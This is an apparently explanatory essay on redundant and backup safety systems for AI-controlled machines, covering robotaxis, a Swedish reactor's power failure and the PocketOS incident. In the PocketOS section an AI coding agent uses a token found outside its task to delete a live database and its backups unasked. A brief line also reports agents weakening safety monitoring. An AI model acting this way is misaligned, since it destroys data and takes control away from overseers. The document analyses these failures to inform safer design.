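Uber removed the one-second delay and let its software brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also quadrupled the limit on how fast braking builds up, so the car can reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. The company saw no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence for how the system would behave in 45 mph traffic.

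Both obstacles were ordinary engineering problems. Volvo's existing backup had its own sensors and logic, and the two channels were well separated up to the brake module, where they had to meet. Nobody had designed how they would work together there, so the engineers removed one of the systems to avoid incompatibility. The same could happen wherever a developer adds an AI to a machine built by someone else, because the machine's original protection was not designed to work alongside a second controller.

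### Why a moving car needs power to become safe

Robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so the backup has to stop the car without human help. From 65 mph (29 m/s), a car braking at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about ten seconds and 140 metres to stop, and it needs steering throughout.

If an ordinary car loses its electrical supply, the driver can still push brake fluid to the brakes by foot and turn the wheels through the steering column, though both take more effort. A robotaxi relies on electric motors and pumps to brake and steer. Designers could use a de-energise-to-trip design, in which springs clamp the brakes when power fails, as they do on heavy lorries when air pressure fails. But a car that brakes without steering would leave its lane at the next bend, and even on a straight road it would stop wherever it was.

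Stopping in the wrong place can cause a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped where vehicles were merging onto US 101, a California freeway. Four vehicles drove around it safely, but a fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A robotaxi therefore needs power until it is out of traffic.

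### Separate supplies, data buses and actuators

A common approach is to split the car's low-voltage supply into two branches, each with its own battery. One branch powers the main AI computer and main brake controller, and the other powers the backup computer and backup brake controller. An electronic switch connects the branches in normal use and opens if the voltage on either side collapses, so a short circuit in the AI computer cuts power only to its own branch. The switch is the most important shared part, because if it sticks closed, one short circuit can cut power to both branches.

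The data links need to be separate too. Many cars carry commands on a CAN bus, a shared pair of wires on which every device receives every message. When two devices start to send at once, the message with the higher priority goes through and the other waits. A faulty computer that constantly sends high-priority messages can therefore block the other devices. Giving the backup computer its own bus to its own actuators prevents this, provided that no gateway between the buses forwards the faulty computer's messages.

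Priority logic is easier for brakes than for steering. Either of two brake controllers can slow the car even if the other does nothing. With steering, one computer may command a left turn around an obstacle while the other commands a right turn, and averaging the two could steer the car straight into it, so the system has to choose one command. In one typical arrangement, the steering controller follows the main computer as long as its messages arrive on time and pass their checks, and switches to the backup when they don't. This works well if the main computer stops working, but not if it sends wrong commands that arrive on time and pass the checks, which is roughly what Uber's software did.

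### What Waymo discloses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has said for years that its cars have duplicate systems. Waymo (2017) listed backups for steering, braking, power and computing, along with thousands of checks per second to find faults. In an undated description of its backup systems, Waymo says that a secondary computer always runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary one has failed.

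Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (August 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the computing system is "like two independent engines" that normally work as one unit, and either takes over if the other has a fault. A standby computer that only has to stop the car can be small and simple. Two halves that share the normal work can do more after a failure, and both are in constant use, so a failed backup is less likely to go unnoticed. But they have more connections through which a fault can pass, and if both run the same driving software, they can make the same mistake at the same moment.

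Waymo does not say whether the two halves run the same software, how one detects a fault in the other, or whether the car can finish its trip on one half. The computers share the vehicle's liquid cooling, and Waymo does not say whether each half could keep working if that system leaked.

Waymo's 2026 description also leaves out the brakes, steering and electrical supply. Fox News, drawing on Waymo's broader safety documents that month, reported a secondary braking system, separate controllers and power supplies for the backup steering, and independent power sources for critical systems. Those are the right parts to list, but the list doesn't show where the power supplies connect or which networks the main and backup systems share. It also omits the priority logic, which was missing in Tempe.

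Waymo uses another layer of protection to catch faults in the AI's judgement. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that a generative model proposes a path for the car and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" checks it. But it also says that the underlying model produces signals for that validation. If the validator relies on the model's own list of objects, it may approve a path through a pedestrian the model missed. The backup in Perception Simplex avoids this by finding obstacles in the laser data with its own geometry. Waymo may do something similar, but it does not say what independent information the validator has, or what the car does when the validator rejects a path.

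### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. They then assign it an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or a rating below A called QM (quality management), meaning ordinary good engineering is enough. A loss of braking at speed would normally be rated D if there is no driver to react.

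Developing a whole system to level D is expensive, and for a neural network nobody has an accepted way to do it. ISO 26262 lets engineers split one requirement between two channels, each of which must be able to meet it alone. A level D requirement can become

- D for one channel and QM for the other
- C and A
- B and B

An easy way to remember this is to count QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4. The two parts then add up to the original level.

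The split into D and QM is the attractive one for AI because the neural network can stay at QM if a simple backup meets the full level D requirement by itself. The brakes that both channels use must also meet level D. This split could work for a narrow requirement such as "brake before hitting a large object in the lane". The Volvo's emergency braking was roughly this type of backup, though Volvo had built it to help a driver. The split is much harder to use for "leave the freeway and stop on the shoulder", because a backup that can do this has to interpret lanes and traffic and is no longer simple.

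A split is valid only if engineers show, with a dependent failure analysis, that the channels are sufficiently independent, and freedom from interference alone is not enough. Splitting also does not relax the limit on random hardware failures. For a level D hazard, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

To meet that target, a car must very rarely lose both of its power supplies to a shared cause. Suppose each supply fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the car needs one minute to reach a safe place after losing one. The chance that the other fails during that minute is about 1 in 600,000. One supply or the other fails every 5,000 hours, so if their failures are independent, the car would lose both about once in 3 billion hours, which easily meets the target.

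If 1% of one supply's failures also disable the other, the car loses all power once in a million hours, a hundred times more often than the target allows. To meet the target, fewer than one in 10,000 failures can disable both supplies. The failure rates are invented, but almost any realistic figures give the same result. The calculation also assumes that the car detects the first failure at once. If the backup battery is dead for 100 hours of driving, there is a 1% chance that the main supply will fail in that time and leave the car without power.

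ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, and Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. It worked as specified, but the specification was inadequate. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. A company could therefore follow ISO 26262 closely, with duplicate power supplies and data buses, and still have a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian.

### Tesla's short-circuiting computers

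Tesla recalled 239,382 cars because, in some of them, software damaged the power components of the computer it ran on. Tesla's filing with the US road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), estimates that 2% of the recalled cars have the defect. When such a car powered up, current could flow in the wrong direction and short-circuit the computer board. The rear-view camera display then stayed blank, which violates a federal rule on rear visibility. The car news site Electrek pointed out that the whole computer fails, and that Tesla mentioned only the camera because that is the part the rule covers.

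Tesla noticed in November 2024 that it was replacing more computers than usual. Its engineers examined the low-voltage battery supply, the hardware versions and the software releases. They found that the computers were short-circuiting when certain software ran on certain hardware, and that cold weather made this more likely. The remedy was a software update that changes the order in which the car powers up. Boards that had already shorted needed replacing. By the end of December, Tesla knew of 887 warranty claims and no collisions.

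Reviewers who checked the software and the wiring separately could have passed both, because the fault lay in how one controlled the other. A hypervisor like the one on the pendulum's chip would not have helped either.

According to the filing, the current could short "the primary and/or secondary power components". Tesla does not say whether the secondary component is a backup for the primary one. If it is, one start-up sequence could destroy both, so the backup would give little protection against this fault. The same concern applies to any robotaxi with two identical computers, because both would start with the same software in the same cold garage. Installing each update on only one computer for the first few weeks would reduce the risk, but the two would then have to work together on different versions.

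This fault was fairly mild because it occurred as the car powered up, when a driverless car could test both computers and stay parked if either failed. The drivers of the recalled cars could also still look over their shoulders and use the mirrors, a backup that does not depend on the computer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The blackout put out traffic lights, but Waymo's cars still had their own power. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it stays stopped until the worker replies. The worker provides information but does not drive the car.

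Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual number and the answers slowed, which left some cars standing at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, so some public accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Not every stop was at a dark signal, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the outage, says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The AI could evidently handle most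 of them, and the cars stalled because of a check that Waymo had added as a precaution.

The whole fleet shares its remote workers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 for about 3,000 cars across the country. That is enough only if the cars need help at different times. If all 70 people are on duty and each answer takes a minute, the cars hardly wait at 60 requests a minute. At 80 a minute, the backlog grows by ten cars every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for more than four minutes. The request figures are invented, but they show why the system could work for hours and then fail quickly.

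Waiting is a reasonable safe state for a single car with an unclear view of an intersection, but many cars waiting together block the street for everyone else. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters, including the first crew at the burning substation.

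The arrangements for clearing stalled cars ran into trouble at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to San Francisco's transportation planning agency (SFCTA, 2026). The blackout had also reached Waymo's own premises, so the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. The blackout had therefore stalled the cars, slowed help in clearing them and disrupted the places they were meant to return to. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because the cars were still on the streets.

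Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor emeritus who studies the safety of automated cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. He seems right about the immediate cause, but the software contained the rule that made each car wait. Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale. The rule was cautious when the fleet had a few dozen cars, but it became a hazard when the fleet grew to several hundred, even though the cars had not changed.

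Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often there. Fewer requests reduce the dependence on remote workers but also remove some human checks on the AI at intersections where it is unsure. The mark is another shared input, so if Waymo applies it to the wrong area or too late, every car there receives the same wrong information.

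A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. A faster line helps crews move stalled cars but does not prevent stalls. Three days after the deadline, dozens of stalled Waymo cars delayed traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks (KQED, 2026).

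## Backup power at Forsmark: one voltage surge across separate supplies

On 25 July 2006, one voltage surge disabled two of the four separate backup power supplies for a reactor at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant. AI played no part in the failure, but the case is useful to anyone designing backup power for an AI-controlled machine. Investigators traced the failure almost second by second, whereas Waymo does not say where its cars' power supplies connect.

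### Why nuclear plants keep cables apart

Nuclear plants separate their cables largely because of a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama on 22 March 1975. Two electricians were sealing air leaks in a cable room below the control room when a candle started the fire, according to CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power. The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* puts the start at about 12:20. About 20 minutes later, instruments and controls for the emergency cooling began to behave strangely. The operator shut the reactor down at 12:51, and three minutes later the electrical boards that supplied its cooling systems lost power.

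The cables for the safety systems and their backups ran through the same room. The fire disabled all emergency core cooling for one reactor and most of it for another (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 2016).

In 1980 the NRC responded with new fire rules. Owners had to show that a fire in any one room would leave at least one system able to cool the core, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*. In practice this meant keeping redundant cables at least 20 feet (6 metres) apart or putting fire barriers between them. Distance protects cables well from fire but not from a voltage surge, which travels along the wires.

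### Four trains with one source

Forsmark 1 is a boiling water reactor that was producing 990 MW of electricity that day. Its safety equipment is divided into four trains, A to D, each with its own pumps, diesel generator and uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Two trains are enough to keep the reactor safe.

In each UPS, a rectifier turns alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC), which keeps a battery charged. An inverter turns the DC back into AC at 220 volts for instruments and controls. If the incoming power fails, the battery takes over without interruption and feeds the inverter for at least two hours. The diesel generator starts within seconds and supplies the train's 500-volt busbar, the conductor that feeds heavier equipment such as pumps.

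The four trains were separate only downstream of a shared supply. In normal operation, they all drew power from the plant's main generators and its connection to the 400,000-volt national grid.

### What happened after 13:20

Staff of the grid operator, Svenska Kraftnät, were working in the switchyard outside the plant when a disconnector opened at 13:20:20. A disconnector is a switch that is not meant to interrupt a heavy current, and its opening created an arc that short-circuited two of the grid's three phases. A protective device should have isolated the fault within 0.1 seconds, but KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training centre, says that errors in preparing the work had left the device inactive.

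The voltage therefore sagged by about half for roughly 0.3 seconds, and the generators' voltage regulators acted strongly to raise it. When breakers then disconnected the station from the grid, the voltage overshot to about 120% of normal. *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems* (Duchac and Noël, 2011) gives 118%.

The table combines KSU's timeline with the one in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009).

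| Time after the short circuit | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Breakers disconnect the station from the 400,000-volt grid |
| 2 seconds | The rectifiers and inverters in trains A and B shut down |
| 24 seconds | The 500-volt busbars in A and C lose their normal supply; diesel C connects, diesel A does not |
| 35 seconds | Loss of instrument power in A and B triggers a full reactor shutdown |
| 37 seconds | The busbars in B and D lose their normal supply; diesel D connects, diesel B does not |
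| 43 seconds | The plant's ordinary busbars have switched to a 70,000-volt regional grid |
| 22 minutes | Operators restore power to A and B by hand |
| 45 minutes | Operators confirm that the reactor is shut down and stable |

The diesels should not have been needed. As the turbines slowed, the frequency of their current fell, and relays should have disconnected the generators early enough for a quick switch to the regional grid. Forsmark had replaced those relays in 2005. The new model worked properly only if the three phases were connected in the right order, and the installers had relied on incorrect markings instead of measuring the phase order.

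All four diesels started. Before a diesel could connect to its busbar, a speed sensor had to confirm that it was turning fast enough, and that sensor ran on the 220-volt supply of the same train. In trains A and B the surge had just disabled that supply, so those two diesels ran without powering anything.

The timeline suggests that the dependency was circular. Each UPS has a bypass that can feed the 220-volt network directly from the incoming AC. Train A switched to its bypass after 18 seconds and got its instruments back, then lost them six seconds later when the 500-volt busbar went dead. The bypass apparently depended on the busbar, the busbar depended on the diesel, and the diesel depended on the 220 volts that the bypass was supplying, so restarting the loop required power from outside it.

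The station's last-resort power source had a similar weakness. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the alternate AC source, apparently the gas turbine, was unavailable because the power supply to its control system had failed.

### When losing power opened the wrong valves

Forsmark's protection logic acts when two of the four trains give a dangerous reading. When trains A and B lost power, several of their signals dropped to zero, and the logic treated the zeros as real readings. For the reactor shutdown this was the right response, and water pressure drove all the control rods into the core. PUR-1 has a similar design, in which the magnets release the rods when they lose power.

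The same logic also opened some of the reactor's pressure relief valves, which let out more steam than necessary. The two working auxiliary pumps could not replace the lost water at high pressure. Over half an hour the pressure fell from 70 bar to 6 bar, and the water dropped to 1.9 metres above the top of the core. High-capacity pumps, which work only at lower pressure, then refilled the vessel.

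Staff at Millstone 2 in the US had identified this danger in 1992, when they found that losing one of the plant's two electrical trains would satisfy the same kind of two-out-of-four logic. The NRC warned American plants the following year, but the agency's 2009 report says it is unclear whether every country acted.

Meanwhile, the operators had to work with part of their control room dark. They had no position readings for half the control rods, so they used the neutron detectors to check that the chain reaction had stopped. After 22 minutes they noticed that the ordinary busbars had power from the regional grid, and closed the breakers connecting A and B to those busbars.

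The core stayed covered throughout, and no radioactive material escaped. According to an assessment by the plant's owner and the regulator, published by KSU, operators would have had time to restore power by hand even if all four trains had failed. If the regional grid had also been dead, they would have had 40 to 60 minutes to find another source. A core meltdown would have become very likely only after about eight hours without any correction. The plant therefore had time in reserve, but most of it depended on people working with incomplete information. The regulator rated the event 2 on the seven-level international scale. According to the event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation, the rating was raised from 1 because of the common-cause failure.

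### Why two of the four supplies survived

The inverters in A and B switched themselves off to avoid damage when the DC voltage inside the UPS rose above their limit. Each rectifier also had a limit, but the inverter's was set lower. If the rectifier had tripped first, it would have cut off the surge and left the inverter running on a healthy battery. Keeping the units in separate rooms made no difference, because all four had the same type of equipment and essentially the same settings.

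Before 1993 the plant used motor-generator sets, in which an electric motor turns a generator. A brief surge barely changes the speed of a heavy rotating mass, so these machines also isolated the equipment they powered from surges, but they needed more maintenance than electronics. Forsmark replaced them without properly analysing what a large surge would do to the new units. The replacement removed a protection that was probably not on any list of safety features.

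The OECD agency says C and D survived "by pure chance", because of small random differences in their protective settings. KSU suggests the cause was small differences in the circuits. The maker, AEG, blamed differences in the voltage that reached each unit. Hans-Peter Nee, a professor of power electronics, doubted AEG's explanation in KTH's *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), written within three weeks of the event. Nee thought a 50% sag lasting 0.3 seconds should have made every unit switch to its battery, and wanted to know why only some had detected the sag.

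None of these explanations suggests that C and D had a designed margin. Suppose, using invented figures, that the four inverters trip at 117%, 118%, 120% and 121% of normal voltage. A surge of 116% disables none of them, one of 119% disables two, and one of 122% disables all four. With limits this close together, losing exactly two is unusual, so the event does not prove that two trains can be relied on to survive a surge.

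A reliability calculation that treated the four units as independent would not account for this. Forsmark's safety analysis had covered a loss of outside power together with the loss of one train, but not with the loss of two.

### What the repairs cost

The Swedish regulator, SKI, let the reactor restart in late September 2006 on several conditions. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011), each UPS had to withstand 130% of normal voltage, and each diesel had to start and connect without help from its UPS. Forsmark also had to prove that the gas turbine worked and show operators the state of the electrical system more clearly after a loss of power.

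The 130% figure covered a repeat of the 2006 surge but not the worst surge the plant could produce. Later simulations showed that rare combinations of faults in the equipment that regulates the generators could push the voltage to about 160%. Forsmark disabled some of that equipment's functions, which lowered the calculated maximum to 142%. It made 142% the new requirement for its safety equipment.

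Olkiluoto 1, a Finnish reactor with a similar electrical design, had a surge of about 150% in May 2008. Its UPS rectifiers tripped and restarted automatically, and the UPS systems kept working. When Finnish engineers reviewed the settings after Forsmark, they found that the rectifiers tripped at 260 volts and the inverters at 279. This was the right order, but they decided to widen the gap. Olkiluoto's experience is fairly good evidence that the order of the trips matters more than the height of the surge, though the plant had also begun fitting faster surge protection.

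Olkiluoto once had the same diesel dependency as Forsmark but removed it between 2000 and 2005. Duchac and Noël think Forsmark's staff probably did not know this. They suggest that designers tell every plant of the same type about such a defect, as aircraft makers do.

The event also stopped other reactors. KSU says four reactors, with a combined output of about 3,000 MW, were shut for about two months. Some of that time was planned refuelling, as Sweden's two nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI, show in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007). Oskarshamn 1, whose battery-backed supplies resembled Forsmark's, did not restart until 20 January 2007.

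Some of the repairs had side effects. Olkiluoto changed its protection to reduce the risk of damage to its other power sources, but its first two reactors could then no longer switch to powering themselves from their own generators when a fault hit the 400,000-volt busbar. Nee had warned that many other faults were possible and that nobody should change a trip level without analysing the consequences in detail. A trip level set too low disconnects healthy equipment, while one set too high lets a surge destroy it.

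### Questions for an AI computer and its backup

A designer can start by tracing both supplies upstream to the point where they join, since a surge from the shared source reaches both UPS units. The designer then needs to know the largest surge that source can produce, including when one protective device fails or acts late. That surge may exceed the level in a product standard. The OECD agency found that nuclear standards commonly assumed a maximum of about 120%, while faults in real plants could produce surges from 110% to 200%.

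Buying the two UPS units from different makers only partly helps. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems* (2013) argues that redundancy and diversity cannot make up for an incomplete list of the conditions that equipment has to withstand. If both makers test to 120%, a surge of 150% may make both units fail. Within each unit, the charger has to disconnect before the inverter does. For a small machine, it may be simpler to run the backup from its own battery during a trip and charge it only when parked, so that no surge from the main supply can reach it on the road.

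Grounding affects how high the voltage can go. In a three-phase system without a solid connection to ground, a fault between one phase and ground raises the other two to √3 times their normal voltage to ground, or about 173%. Parts of the Swedish plants use such systems. The insulation there can withstand this voltage, but according to the 2009 report, it is unclear how anyone had checked that the equipment would also keep working correctly. The electronics in an AI computer and its backup need to be checked for both insulation strength and correct operation at the raised voltage.

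Start-up dependencies are harder to find because they have no effect while the main supply works. The designer has to list everything the backup needs in its first minute and trace each item to its source. The list may include control voltage, a speed or clock signal, cooling, a network address or permission to close a breaker. If a backup controller loads its settings from a server on the AI's supply, it has the same problem as diesels A and B. A drawing may not show such a link, so engineers also need to test the backup by cutting the power.

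A backup may not need electrical power. At Forsmark, stored water pressure drove in the control rods. The batteries in all four trains also kept their DC busbars powered, even where the inverters had shut down. The agency's 2013 paper therefore recommends that modern plants feed equipment that cannot tolerate an interruption directly from DC, which removes the inverter as a point of failure. Many small industrial controllers already run on 24 volts DC, so this is often easy for a backup, though perhaps not for the AI computer.

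When losing power triggers an action, the designer has to check whether that action is safe for each function separately, and for the loss of two supplies as well as one. Opening a relief valve, for example, is safe only in some circumstances.

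## An AI agent that deleted a database and its backups: PocketOS

Forsmark's backup supplies failed together because they shared a source of power. Computer systems can have a similar weakness when one login is enough to delete both a service and its backups. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

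No one's life depended on the PocketOS backups, which were there to recover lost records, whereas a shutdown system has to stop a machine before it hurts someone. But the PocketOS deletion resembles the attack at Petro Rabigh, because in both cases access to the working system extended to its backup. At Petro Rabigh, that access let intruders reprogram the shutdown controllers.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

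Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the service, when it hit a credential error. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the error by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting provider Railway.

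The agent needed a token to do this. A token is a secret string that a program presents instead of a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and did not know it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway one command containing the token and the ID of the volume that held the live database. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume.

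The newest copy that Crane could restore himself was three months old and kept offsite by PocketOS, according to The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent’s Confession After Deleting a Firm’s Entire Database* (2026). On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

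Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

### What the reports get wrong

Some records of the incident, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still give a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure comes from Crane's post and is how long he had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote it. By then his customers were working from the three-month-old copy, which had large gaps. The full data came back about two days after the deletion, so the disruption lasted longer than 30 hours but the data loss was temporary. The Guardian says restoring the old copy took more than two days, but Crane wrote on Saturday that his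 customers were already using it.

Crane also wrote that the agent had deleted every backup on the volume. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the command made the backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. He adds that Railway keeps separate offsite "disaster backups" for events such as a data-centre failure. Neither he nor Cooper has said which copy Railway used. Both accounts are probably accurate from each man's point of view, because Railway's staff could reach backups that Crane could not.

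Customers could not have counted on that help. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer who had deleted the wrong volume with the same command asked for help on Railway's forum in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. According to a reply in an earlier thread, umvision's *Data Loss*, Railway kept no copies beyond those in its backup feature. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the disaster backups. Perhaps the support staff did not know about them, or Railway restored PocketOS by a method it did not normally offer.

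### One token, one command, one volume

The test environment failed to contain the agent's mistake because the token also worked in the live environment. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's site had not made the choice obvious.

Each is partly right. According to Railway's *Public API*, a customer can limit a token to one workspace or to one environment within a project. But Railway offers no way to limit a token to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses, except through a system for outside apps. Crane's token was for managing web addresses, presumably those of live services. A token limited to the live environment could have done that job, but it could probably still have deleted the live database.

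Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. They were snapshots, which save space by storing only the data that has changed and sharing the rest with the live volume. A snapshot is useful when a bad update damages some records, but it is not a second copy of the data. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but few people would expect backups to work that way.

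For a deleted volume at PocketOS, the shared fraction c in the chemical plant's accident formula would be 1. Even perfect hourly snapshots would have disappeared with the volume, so more reliable backups would not have helped.

The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than the command it sent. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advised readers to treat such self-reported details with caution. A language model can give a plausible account of its behaviour that has little to do with the cause. Railway confirms the token and the command, and those are enough to show which separations were missing.

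### Changes that would have prevented the loss

Several changes could each have prevented the loss or made it small. The table also shows what each would leave exposed.

| What happened | Change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token for the live system | Keep such tokens off any machine an agent uses | An agent may need some live access for its work |
| The token could delete volumes | Limit the token to managing web addresses | Other tokens still need the power to delete |
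| Railway deleted the volume at once | Delay every deletion by 48 hours | Nobody may notice in time |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Keep daily copies in a separate account | An agent may obtain that account's login too |

Delayed deletion was the easiest of these because Railway already had it for volumes deleted through its website. Those volumes stayed recoverable for 48 hours, and the owner received an email with a link to restore them. Deletion commands sent by programs skipped this delay.

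A 48-hour delay works well when the damage is obvious, as it was at PocketOS, where Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. If an agent deleted only the backups, the service would keep running, and the 48 hours could easily pass before anyone checked. An alarm would help only if the agent could not turn it off. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

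Delaying the deletion of volumes also does not protect data deleted inside a working database. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who lost live business records this way in May 2026 asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The customer was told that Railway could not reverse a database command and that its safeguards covered only the deletion of the volume itself. So an agent with the database password could still do much the same damage.

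A separate account protects against both kinds of deletion, but if the live system logs in to it to deliver copies, anyone who controls the live system may be able to use that login to delete them. It is safer for the backup account to log in to the live database with read-only permission and collect the copies itself, because the live system then needs no login to the backup account.

In *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway recommends a scheduled job that exports the database to separate storage. The guide's example puts that storage in the same project as the database and suggests having the backup script delete old copies. An agent that found the script's login could therefore delete every copy, and an agent with an account-wide token might be able to delete the storage too. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is the better choice.

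Unalterable copies protect the data even if an agent gets into the backup account. Many storage services let the owner lock a file until a set date. In the strictest mode, the service blocks changes and deletions before then, even by the account's administrator. With one copy a night and a 30-day lock, about 30 copies are always protected from the agent, and a deletion would lose at most about a day of data instead of three months. At Railway's storage price of 1.5 cents per gigabyte per month, 30 copies of a 10-gigabyte database would cost $4.50 a month.

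Locking a backup also preserves any errors in it, so if an agent has been corrupting records for six weeks, all 30 copies will contain some of the damage. Owners can guard against this by keeping a few older copies for longer. They also need to practise restoring the copies, as Railway's guide recommends.

Two accounts with the same provider still share a point of failure. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Railway also ran customers' programs on its own machines and at Amazon, but the system that directed traffic to them was at Google. Within hours, all its customers' services were unreachable, and the disruption lasted about eight hours. Customers could not reach their database backups either, according to InfoQ (2026).

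The Australian pension fund UniSuper had a worse version of this problem when Google Cloud deleted its data, even though the fund had copied it between regions. The fund also had backups elsewhere, as The Pragmatic Engineer notes in *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. Neither incident involved an AI agent, and in both, the customer's tokens made no difference because the provider had authority over everything.

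### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. He had paid for a leading model and given it explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions. In December 2025, a Cursor employee had already acknowledged a serious bug in one of the tool's restrictions. Cooper's statement to ABC News emphasized the customer's role more, describing a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an outdated route into Railway's system.

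Some readers blamed Crane for giving an agent the power to delete volumes. He did so unknowingly, by leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it, and his only independent copy of the data was three months old. Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) a few days later.

The agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested, which is a failure of both the model and the tool around it. But Crane is right that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". Purdue's reactor calculation assumed that the control system would do the worst it could, and a backup for an AI agent's work should likewise survive the worst the agent could do. By that standard, the loss of the backups was mainly the fault of Railway, which let one command delete them with the data, and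 to a lesser extent of PocketOS, which had no recent copy elsewhere. The customer's mistake on 13 April supports this view, because the customer lost live data through the same command and did not blame an agent.

Railway changed the command within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the 48-hour delay for deletions sent by programs, and Abdelwahab says the company also delayed the deletion of the backups. Two weeks later, *Changelog #0290* (2026) announced a feature that continuously archives database changes to separate storage. Customers can use it to restore a database to a chosen moment in about the past four weeks, but only if they turned it on beforehand.

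Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so the data and snapshots are still deleted together, though now after a two-day delay. Railway also encourages agents to connect through a service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" when using this service, which seems too confident. The agent at PocketOS was not using it, and an agent that finds an ordinary token in a file can still bypass it.

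### Why Replit's customer got his data back

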